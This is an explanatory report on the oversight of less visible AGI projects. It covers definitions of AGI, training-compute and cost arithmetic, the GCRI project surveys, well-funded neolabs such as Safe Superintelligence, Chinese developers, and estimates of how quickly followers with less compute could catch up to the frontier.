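# AGI development outside the leading chatbot companies, and the oversight of less visible projects

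## What counts as a less visible AI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The short primer *AGI*, from the AI-testing organisation METR, cites statements by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek that they intend to build it. Most of what the public knows about progress towards AGI comes from a few companies with publicly available chatbots, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to a slightly lesser extent Meta and xAI. Other developers pursue AGI with large budgets and no product, or publish their work where few people look. A government or company could also run a secret project. If any of these projects caught up with the leading companies, regulators and the public might not find out for some time.

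### What AGI means, and why people dispute it

Definitions of AGI differ widely. METR quotes one of the earliest, from a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security, which required machines to rival the human brain in complexity and speed and to be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A 2023 Google DeepMind paper divided AGI into five levels and placed the ChatGPT and Gemini of the time on the lowest, "Emerging AGI", so on that scale a weak form of AGI already existed. METR's own definition is much more demanding and covers only AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months.

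*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure AGI against a well-educated adult. It draws ten mental abilities from a psychological theory of human cognition, gives each 10% of the total score, and assesses models with adapted human tests. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with both getting zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced both, so the method now matters more than the scores. The paper deliberately leaves out the specialised know-how that employers pay for. A model could therefore do most paid work better than people, which would meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, and still score below 100% because it cannot store new long-term memories.

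Some writers doubt that a better test would end the dispute. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ too much in schooling, culture and access to tools for "human-level" to be a fixed standard, and that there is no agreed list of tasks or way to combine the results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats AGI as a contested concept that rival parties define to their own advantage. It cites the 2023 dispute over a claim that an early frontier model showed "sparks" of general intelligence, in which both sides largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence.

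The definition of AGI has had financial consequences. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces this clause over seven years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. At first the only public definition was the sentence in OpenAI's charter. In December 2024, the press reported documents that tied AGI to the ability to earn early investors their maximum return, about $100 billion. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI, but The Decoder objected in *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* that neither company had given the panel a clear definition or public criteria. New terms in April 2026 made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of technical progress,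 which Willison reads as the end of the clause. Even two large companies with good lawyers could not agree on a lasting test in those seven years, so an announcement of AGI from a company that has shown nobody its model would do very little to establish that it had built AGI.

Comparing developers is easier because it doesn't require a definition of AGI. The question is whether a little-known company's model beats the best one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time, whether or not the model is public. However, outsiders observe only the public models, so the best model in the world may be one that they have never used.

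### What it takes to train a large model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run these data through a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") when the network makes mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. In post-training, people supply further examples and judge the model's answers, and the developer rewards the model for good ones. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires specialised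 researchers and engineers as well as machines.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A rough estimate needs four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × running time in seconds

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, at 40% of full speed for 90 days. The run would use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in total, and would pass 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in three US state laws, after 29 days.

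Compute measures what goes into a model, and capability can rise without more of it. Better methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, which researchers call algorithmic efficiency. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a cheap way to gain capability, but its reliance on a stronger model means it cannot directly advance the frontier.

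A developer releases a model when it lets outsiders use it through an app, a paid connection to its servers or downloadable weights. Before release, or instead of it, the developer can use the model inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment and note that internal versions often have fewer safeguards and more privileges than public ones, such as permission to launch training runs. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, since revised) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that appear to have been deployed internally before release. At a company that sells its models, this period of internal-only use ends on the release date, but a company with no product has no such date.

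### Unpublicised, overlooked and concealed projects

An outsider can miss a project because its developer publishes nothing about it, publishes work that hardly anyone reads, or hides the project altogether.

An unpublicised project is work at a known company that publishes little or nothing about its methods or results. The obvious example is Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024. It has raised $8 billion, according to figures from The Economist repeated in Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, but *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that it published no research in its first two years. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies sometimes need this kind of silence to protect trade secrets. The fitting remedy is a duty to disclose, because a regulator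 already knows which company to ask and lacks only the right to an answer.

An overlooked project is documented openly by its developers but gets little attention from regulators, the press and evaluators. Even specialists can miss such work. In 2017 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, tried to list the world's AGI projects and found 45. GCRI's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* raised the figure for 2017 to 70, after adding a company database, a code-sharing site and readers' suggestions to the search. Many of the projects were small, so the revision is evidence of how much the first search missed, but little evidence of where the frontier was. A disclosure law would add almost nothing for overlooked projects, because their documents are already public. Someone has to read those documents, in several languages if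 necessary, and test any models.

A concealed project is one whose existence its owner deliberately hides. No confirmed AGI project of this kind is on the public record, but a hypothetical example is a defence ministry that trains a large model in a secret data centre and enters the cost in its budget under another name. GCRI saw no indication in 2020 that militaries or other parts of government were pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but its researchers worked only from open publications and would have missed a well-hidden project. Disclosure duties are weak here, since an owner willing to hide a data centre is unlikely to report it. Overseers would have to detect the project from evidence that the owner does not fully control, such as chip purchases, electricity use or the accounts of former staff.

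These labels apply to projects, and one company can have several kinds at once. It may publish papers about one model, keep quiet about another and hide a third even from its investors. Projects can also change category, as when an overlooked developer becomes famous after a good release, or a research group stops publishing because its results have become valuable. The leading chatbot companies also have unreleased models that they don't publicise. Outsiders can use these companies' released models as a lower bound when estimating what the unreleased ones can do, but they have no such bound for a developer that has released nothing.

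### How outsiders learn what a developer can do

Once a model is public, evidence about it is plentiful. Users report failures that the developer missed, and researchers test it for dangerous abilities. Independent testers compare it with its rivals on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method. The developer usually publishes a system card, a safety document that describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Research papers may explain how the developer trained it. Competitors can use its price to estimate roughly what it costs to run, and if customers keep paying for it, that is evidence that it does useful work. Evidence from customers is valuable because systems often perform worse in real conditions than in controlled tests, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap".

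Nearly all of these channels open only when a system is released. Kwon and Casper give a similar list for released systems (market entry, user reports, researchers' analysis, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors) and conclude that internal deployment generates no such signals. That is slightly too strong, because a developer can publish a paper or a test result about a model it keeps to itself. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that an unreleased experimental model had solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level. Investors' comments can also draw attention to unreleased models. In August 2026 a venture capitalist's post about an unnamed model helped to start a rumour, which 机器之心 passed on, that Safe Superintelligence was about to release its first model. Neither kind of evidence can replace public access, since developers can leave out unflattering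 results and nobody outside can check a rumour.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how companies may discover what their systems can do, for good or harm, by using them in-house and testing them with early users. A small laboratory without customers has fewer people to notice an unexpected ability, so even an honest report from it might be incomplete.

Oversight can begin before release. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site, and to drug companies, which must submit detailed trial protocols before testing begins. For AI, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of their internal models, in system cards or confidential reports to regulators.

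### Two claims that can come apart

The worry about less visible projects rests on two claims. The capability claim is that an unpublicised, overlooked or concealed project could reach frontier capability. The oversight claim is that current overseers would notice this late (after the developer has begun to use the model for serious work) or not at all. Both claims concern the frontier, so neither depends on how AGI is defined.

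The capability claim and the oversight claim can each be true without the other. If a small company overtook OpenAI with a new training method but gave regulators a full account of the model before using it, the capability claim would be true and the oversight claim would be false in that case. If regulators knew nothing about any company without a product, but the price of chips and researchers kept every such company two years behind the leaders, the oversight claim would be true, but none of those companies would have a frontier model.

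The claims about capability and oversight also need different evidence. Costs, research methods and the record of followers catching up are relevant to capability, while oversight depends on the wording of laws and the reach of monitoring. A company's silence doesn't show that its model is good, and a surprising model from an unknown company doesn't prove that regulators couldn't have learned about it earlier. The oversight claim may be true of concealed projects but false of overlooked ones, whose papers officials could have read.

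The probability that the capability claim will come true also matters, because a remote possibility justifies less expense and intrusion than an even chance. But there would be some reason to accept the oversight claim even if every less visible project were behind the frontier today, because regulators who cannot examine such projects would have no reliable way to tell when one had caught up.

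## The companies outside the leading labs and what they disclose

Overseeing less visible AGI projects first requires a list of them. The think tank GCRI compiled one in 2017 and another in 2020. Since then, journalists and investors have made rougher counts of "neolabs", a press term for recently founded AI companies that put long-term research before products and revenue. These lists give a fair idea of how many projects exist and how much money they have, but very little information about how good their models are.

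### Two attempts at a census

Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found that most of the original 45 projects were at universities or companies. Almost all of the 45, including all the larger ones, were in the United States or an allied country. The academic projects mostly aimed to advance knowledge, while the corporate ones tended to promise benefits to humanity and were more likely to work on safety.

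Baum repeated the survey in 2020 with two colleagues, McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy. They read recent issues of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and the proceedings of the AGI conferences, followed up older surveys, and ran keyword searches on Google, Google Scholar and LinkedIn. They also searched the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted a project as active if it had posted a visible update in the previous three years. The update didn't have to show progress, because a group might be doing its research in private.

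GCRI left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Deep learning underlies all of the leading chatbots, but even in 2020 there were too many deep-learning projects to examine individually. The survey therefore selected projects largely by their declared aims, so it could include a tiny group that announced an AGI project on GitHub but omit a strong deep-learning team that never mentioned AGI, or list it only in an appendix.

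The 2020 survey found 72 active projects, with participants in 37 countries. The United States led 32 of them, China five and the United Kingdom four. Private companies ran or took part in 39, universities in 15, and government bodies in only three. Nine had some connection with a military, mostly through grants for basic research. Thirty-three projects published at least some of their code, five offered it on request, and GCRI found none online for the other 34.

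Most of the projects were small or medium-sized. GCRI classed projects with about five or fewer full-time staff as "small" and those with about 50 or more as "large", though it also considered funding and publications. The four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. GCRI warned that size might be a misleading guide to a project's ability to build AGI, and the later history of these four supports the warning. OpenAI and DeepMind now produce some of the world's best models, while the brain-simulation projects have produced nothing comparable.

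Information about safety was scarcer, and GCRI could establish a position for only 34 of the 72 projects. Eighteen of those had dedicated work on AGI safety, 12 acknowledged the problem without working on it, and four dismissed it. GCRI's researchers took this as a strong sign that neglect of safety was widespread, although they accepted that some projects may pay attention to it without saying so publicly. The reasons for silence probably vary. A two-person project may never have thought about safety, whereas a secretive company may have an undisclosed internal policy.

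GCRI calls its total a lower bound because its researchers used only public information and searched mainly in English. It has since revised its 2017 total upward, which shows that the first search missed more than a third of the projects now known from that year.

Better searching accounts for much of the difference. Of the 39 projects that were new to the 2020 list, 14 turned up on Crunchbase, 11 on GitHub and one through a reader's suggestion. With its 2017 methods alone, GCRI would have found only 13 new projects. But no search of public sources in 2017 could have found six projects that were active then but not yet publicly visible. Some may have been kept hidden on purpose, and others may have been slow to put up a website. GCRI suggests that about six active projects may also have been missing from public sources in 2020. That estimate is likely to be too low, because it is based on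 projects that later went public and leaves out any that closed quietly or are still hidden.

It is unclear whether anyone has repeated this exercise since 2020, and the list is out of date. Twelve of the 45 projects in the first survey were inactive by the second, and Anthropic, xAI and all of the neolabs discussed below were founded after both surveys.

### How many neolabs there are

The more recent counts cover only start-ups with substantial funding. In October 2026, Singh reported figures from The Economist showing that 29 neolabs founded over two years had raised a total of $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of them, or at most ten, had a commercial offering. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration. By that narrow measure, the neolabs are about as open as the projects that GCRI surveyed in 2020, but outsiders can learn little about a company's best model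 from a demonstration.

The average is nearly $800 million per company. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build from scratch, so the average neolab could in principle afford one serious attempt. However, a few huge rounds raise the average greatly. Safe Superintelligence alone would account for about a third of the money, if The Economist's two-year window includes its rounds.

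Other counts differ from The Economist's. Radical Ventures' *the rise of the neolab* gives figures of more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion over three years. The longer period explains some of the gap, and "neolab" has no fixed definition. Radical Ventures also invests in these companies, so it has a reason to present them as flourishing. In January 2026, Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* gave only a general estimate of "in the dozens", from researchers and investors. The Economist's count is probably the best of the three, because it has a stated period and doesn't come from an investor.

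New companies can also appear faster than anyone updates a list of them. Huxiu's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026) counted at least nine AI companies worldwide that reached a $1 billion valuation between January and early September 2026, within six months of their founding. A few years earlier, this usually took about five years. Several of the nine make robots or robot parts, and only one, a maker of robotic hands, was profitable. Almost none of the others had a product or revenue, so investors valued them mainly on the founders' previous careers.

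A valuation of this kind is poor evidence that a company's research is going well. Mint reports that critics think most neolabs have little chance of making a profit or launching a winning product. Founders with a strong record are more likely than most people to build a good model, but that record was public before they started the company, so the valuation adds little evidence.

### Safe Superintelligence

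Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month after he left OpenAI. His co-founders were Daniel Gross, a venture capitalist who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*. SSI says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks, so by most definitions SSI is aiming beyond AGI.

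The company has stayed small, with about 20 employees in Silicon Valley and Tel Aviv in early 2025 and about 50 by that July. BGR, summarising an investigation by The Wall Street Journal, reported that SSI discouraged staff from naming their employer on LinkedIn and had job candidates leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, before they entered the office. Sutskever was looking for promising newcomers he could train, and few of the team were well known in Silicon Valley. This may also have made the company harder to follow, since outsiders often guess at a laboratory's plans from the specialists it hires. CTech found no sign on the Tel Aviv office and described the website as a single page of text.

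SSI keeps its work secret, but its existence is public. It has named investors, a press contact and a well-known chief executive. By late July 2026 it had still released no notable model or research paper, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its launch, and then another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. On 27 July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA announced an investment in SSI without giving the amount. A person briefed on the deal said it was $5 billion (Seetharaman, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*), a figure Bloomberg had already reported.

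Sources disagree slightly about the total. The Economist reports $8 billion, which matches the $3 billion Mint reported in January plus $5 billion from NVIDIA. SiliconANGLE, citing data from the research firm PitchBook, reports "more than $7 billion". The two figures are compatible if PitchBook's is a cautious minimum, and $8 billion is the better estimate because it follows from the known rounds. However, the evidence for $5 billion of it comes from anonymous sources, and neither company has confirmed the sum.

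The deal gives SSI access to Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation of AI computing systems. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes a post in which SSI said the investment would let it multiply its computing power by ten within 12 months. SSI did not give the starting point, so outsiders can't tell how much computing power it would have. For illustration, if SSI started with 2,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of full speed, it would end up with 20,000, and a training run on all of them would take about 145 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If it started with 10,000 of the same chips, it would end up with 100,000 and could reach the same total in 29 days. The actual starting point could be far from both of these examples.

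NVIDIA (2026) also disclosed that it entered the partnership after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". Two people briefed on the deal told Seetharaman that the companies had put it together within weeks. Sutskever said SSI had research "worthy of scaling up".

This is better evidence than a valuation based on the founders' careers. NVIDIA employs people who can judge AI research, and it apparently committed billions of dollars after looking at SSI's. But NVIDIA makes the systems that SSI will use, so some of the investment may come back as sales. It also backs several competing AI companies, so it doesn't need to believe that SSI will beat the others. Neither company has said whether NVIDIA examined a trained model, the results of small experiments or only a plan. Sutskever's wording suggests that SSI had not yet tried its method at large scale in July 2026.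 Outsiders can reasonably conclude at most that SSI has results that impressed a knowledgeable investor and will soon have the means to test them properly.

### Other neolabs compared

SSI is unusually secretive. Thinking Machines Lab, launched in February 2025 by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, planned to share its scientific findings with other researchers, according to Techzine's *AI startup Thinking Machines raises two billion*, which gives the company's mission as developing "collaborative general intelligence." BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia and Jane Street back Mira Murati’s AI start-up* (2025) reports that five months after its launch, the company had raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion but had no product or revenue. Nearly two-thirds of the team had worked at OpenAI.

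Thinking Machines has since launched Tinker, a platform that lets researchers and developers adapt AI models to their own purposes. The company also plans to install at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, which would draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. NVIDIA, which has invested in the company, says these systems will support both the training of frontier models and services for customers. Outsiders can therefore learn more about Thinking Machines than about SSI, but using Tinker would not necessarily reveal the strongest model the company has trained for itself.

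Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, announced Discovery Loop in August 2026 with three longtime Google colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that by December the company had 43 staff and had raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round. The company wants to automate the cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running an experiment, evaluating the result and learning from it. It will start with machine learning, the field its own systems depend on.

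Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) notes that Discovery Loop will start with internal deployment, as its own first customer, and has given no launch date. The company shares early results with a small group of companies. Its investors include more than 200 individuals, among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Dean says that each member of the team is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows. He published no data to support this claim, and nobody outside the company can test it.

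LeCun has his own neolab, AMI Labs, which Huxiu says is doing only research in its first year. Huxiu also lists RSI, a company with no public model. Flapping Airplanes is a much smaller investment. Ben Spector, 25, who took leave from his doctorate at Stanford to run it, told investors he had no near-term plans to make money and no idea for a hit product. They still put in $180 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 billion.

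The table compares five of these companies. Its last column covers only what the public can use or read, and leaves out anything investors have seen in private.

| Company | Stated aim | Does it say it seeks general intelligence? | Known resources | What the public can use or read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | A safe superintelligence | Yes, and more | About $8 billion; about 50 staff in July 2025; tenfold rise in compute planned | No notable model or paper by July 2026 |
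| Thinking Machines | "Collaborative general intelligence" | Yes | At least $2 billion; at least one gigawatt of computing systems planned | Tinker, a platform for adapting models |
| Discovery Loop | AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering | No | $1.2 billion; 43 staff in December 2026 | No product; founder's posts about the company |
| AMI Labs | Research on a new basis for AI | Unclear | Valuation above $1 billion | No product; research only in its first year |
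| Flapping Airplanes | A new way to train AI models | Unclear | $180 million | No product in January 2026 |

Some other neolabs have narrower aims. Mint describes Humans&, which raised $480 million to build AI that helps people work together, and Periodic Labs, which started with $300 million to automate scientific research. Reflection AI raised $2 billion to build an open-source model. If it publishes the model as planned, outsiders will be able to test it directly.

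A company's stated aim is a weak guide to whether it deserves attention. Discovery Loop doesn't claim to be building AGI, but a system that could automate machine learning research would be very useful to anyone who was trying to build it. Under the rule GCRI applied in 2020, a deep-learning company with Discovery Loop's stated aim would probably have stayed off the main list. A regulator who looked only for declared AGI projects would make the same mistake, and companies could easily avoid notice by not declaring that they were building AGI.

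A company's stated safety goals also reveal little about its practice. SSI says it will keep safety ahead of capability, and Thinking Machines says it wants to build systems that are safer and more reliable than its rivals'. A safety policy would go further than these goals by specifying which dangerous abilities the company tests for, what results would make it stop, and who has the authority to stop it. Press coverage of the neolabs concentrates on funding rounds and valuations and rarely mentions such policies, though a company may still have one.

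### Large firms better known for other business

The public knows about neolabs mainly because of their funding rounds. A start-up without revenue has to raise money from investors, and the company or its investors usually announce the deal. A large firm can pay for research from its profits, so it has no funding round to announce. GCRI's 2020 list included AI groups at Microsoft and Uber, but it was based on what those groups had published, and it is too old to show what they or their successors are doing now.

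More recent evidence shows large firms mainly as partners and investors. Radical Ventures describes how Microsoft partnered with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic in the years after ChatGPT appeared. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has invested in both SSI and Discovery Loop, so one of the leading chatbot companies has a stake in two possible challengers. The trading firm Jane Street joined the 2025 funding round for Thinking Machines. None of these investments is evidence that the investor is secretly training a frontier model of its own, since a trading firm, for example, may simply expect the shares to rise.

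NVIDIA may know more about the neolabs as a group than any government does. It has invested in SSI, Thinking Machines, and four of the nine fast-growing companies on Huxiu's list, while its rival AMD has invested in three of the nine. NVIDIA knows what it sells to these companies and has seen some of SSI's research, but it has strong commercial reasons to keep that knowledge private.

### Less-watched Chinese developers

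China led only five of the 72 projects on GCRI's 2020 list and took part in four more. The Chinese entries ranged from the AI laboratories of Baidu and Tencent, two of the country's largest internet companies, to a project called He4o on GitHub. GCRI's researchers searched mainly in English, so they may have missed more projects in China than in the United States.

A recent example is 语用科技 (roughly "Pragmatics Technology"), a company that Lin Junyang registered in Shanghai in May 2026. Lin previously led the Qwen family of models at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and left in March. Qwen became one of the most widely used sets of open models, with more than a billion downloads and over 200,000 versions adapted by other developers. According to Huxiu, investors valued Lin's new company at about $2 billion by August, when it had no product or revenue. Its website listed just four areas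 of work: digital agents, physical agents, frontier research and real products.

Outsiders could download and test the models from Lin's old team but have nothing comparable from his new one. Lin controls about 88% of the company, an unusually large share for a founder who has taken this much outside money, so few other owners would have the votes to insist on more disclosure if he opposed it.

Established Chinese developers may be becoming more open, at least about their finances. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the country's leading AI companies are hurrying to list on the stock market to pay for their competition with American frontier models. To list, a company normally has to publish its accounts, its main shareholders and the chief risks to its business. Those documents would help outsiders estimate its spending on computing and research.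 But they are meant to protect investors, and would not usually include the results of tests for dangerous capabilities or descriptions of unreleased models.

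## Catching up with the frontier on less money and fewer chips

Most neolabs have far less computing power than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Since 2023, developers have tried to catch up by raising enough money to match the leaders' training runs, finding methods that need less compute, and building on models that others have trained. Several got within months of the frontier, but those three companies have kept the lead among public models.

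### What a large training run costs

A training run of 10^26 FLOP is within the range of leading models from 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives speculative estimates of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4.

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and a developer runs it at 40% of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

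FLOP per chip = 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^21

chips needed = 10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000

chip-hours = 32,000 × 2,160 hours ≈ 69 million

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a similar scale, with 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a frontier model.

Rental prices vary with the type of chip, the length of the contract and demand. Each extra dollar per hour adds $69 million to the cost of the run. The run would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour, the rate the Chinese developer DeepSeek assumed in its published costs, and about $280 million at $4 an hour. Buying the chips takes more money upfront. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, so 32,000 of them at $30,000 each would cost nearly $1 billion, excluding buildings and power.

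At the $2 rate, the $8 billion that Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has reportedly raised would pay for more than 50 such runs, but a realistic budget also has to cover the work that leads up to a final run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, even at MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with much less compute than the leaders.

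Experiments are expensive because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer therefore has to test promising ideas on big models, and some of those tests will fail.

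Data and staff cost money too. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice tasks they use in post-training. Junior research scientists at the two companies earn about $350,000 a year, so 50 of them would cost $17.5 million a year. Senior researchers can cost far more, but a small company's wage bill would still usually be less than the cost of one large training run.

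Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. SSI's entire funding would last about ten weeks at that rate. The comparison exaggerates SSI's disadvantage, because Anthropic also has to run its models for customers and SSI has no customers. But it shows that a company with enough money for a frontier-sized training run may still be unable to afford a frontier-sized research programme.

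### How long a follower needs

Algorithmic efficiency lets a developer with fewer chips reach the same capability later. Suppose a follower has one tenth of the leader's compute, the follower's compute stays constant, and both begin with the same methods. If efficiency grows g-fold each year, the follower can match the leader's present model once efficiency has improved tenfold:

g^t = 10, so t = ln(10) ÷ ln(g) years

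The wait is 2.1 years if g is 3 and about seven months if g is 60. For a follower with one hundredth of the leader's compute, both waits would double.

Researchers disagree widely about g. A 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from language models released between 2012 and 2023 that the pre-training compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and colleagues, gave a sixfold yearly improvement. Ho has since given tenfold as a best guess in Epoch AI's essay on the drivers of progress. The highest of the prominent estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

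| Estimate | Yearly improvement (g) | Stated uncertainty | Wait with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | 16 | See overall estimate | 10 months |
| MIRI, overall estimate | 20 | 2 to 200 | 9 months |
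| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | See overall estimate | 7 months |

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training and leaves out gains from post-training, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers. MIRI's analysis includes some of those gains and measures "catch-up", or how quickly anyone can reproduce a capability that already exists. Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower knows the goal is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. It is the better measure of how soon a small company could match today's leaders, but a poor guide to whether it could overtake them.

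*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates that put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year and argues that they have separate explanations. Two concern training, while the third concerns the cost of running models and mostly reflects distillation into smaller ones. The agreement between the three estimates is therefore weak evidence that the threefold figure is correct.

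The estimate also depends on the method. MIRI took a series of scores on a general benchmark index and, for each score, picked out the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly improvement. In MIRI's full post, the slopes range from about twofold a year at one score to about 30,000-fold at another, because some of the lines rest on only two or three efficient models. The median slope is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is nearly 60-fold.

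One reader objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 were inflating the result because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, making later models look extremely efficient by comparison. When MIRI's researcher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, while the median stayed at 16. The reader withdrew that claim but still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers have got better at training models for the benchmarks themselves. The median is the safer number because a few extreme cases can't change it much.

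A more serious problem for small developers is that some improvements may work much better at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, with the LSTM, an older type. The Transformer made training about six times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, though the exact figure is unreliable because it is so far beyond the scale of the experiments. If the pattern holds, a company with a tenth of a rival's compute gets less benefit from the same idea.

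Better data may explain much of the remaining progress. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that changes in the models' design can account for that. Carefully selected and computer-generated text probably helped a great deal. Progress from better data is more encouraging for small companies, because they can buy or generate good data without a huge training run.

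On these estimates, a well-run company with a tenth of the leader's compute would plausibly need between nine months and two years to reach the leader's current level.

### Why the leader can stay ahead

By the time a developer with less money and fewer chips matches a frontier model, the leader will probably have a better one. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of better methods. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of capability, and the performance effect lets every developer get more capability from the compute it already has. Because the company with the most compute also benefits, it is likely to reach new capabilities first, and others get them later.

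The same arithmetic shows how large the delay would be. If both companies use the same methods and both increase their compute h-fold a year, the follower remains behind by:

lag = ln(10) ÷ ln(g × h) years

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending is only a rough proxy for training compute, but if h is 4, the lag is 11 months when g is 3 and about seven and a half months when g is 10. Faster progress (a higher g) therefore helps a small company stay close to the frontier, but never lets it catch up or overtake.

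In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 distinguishes two measures of how far behind a follower is: how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, and how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. Published gaps usually use the first measure. The second is a forecast, and it can be much longer if the follower is running out of chips or losing its source of ideas.

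The leaders also have advantages that are not in the formula. They can pay more for researchers, run more experiments, and copy useful methods from their rivals' papers. Many of the field's major advances, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute at the time.

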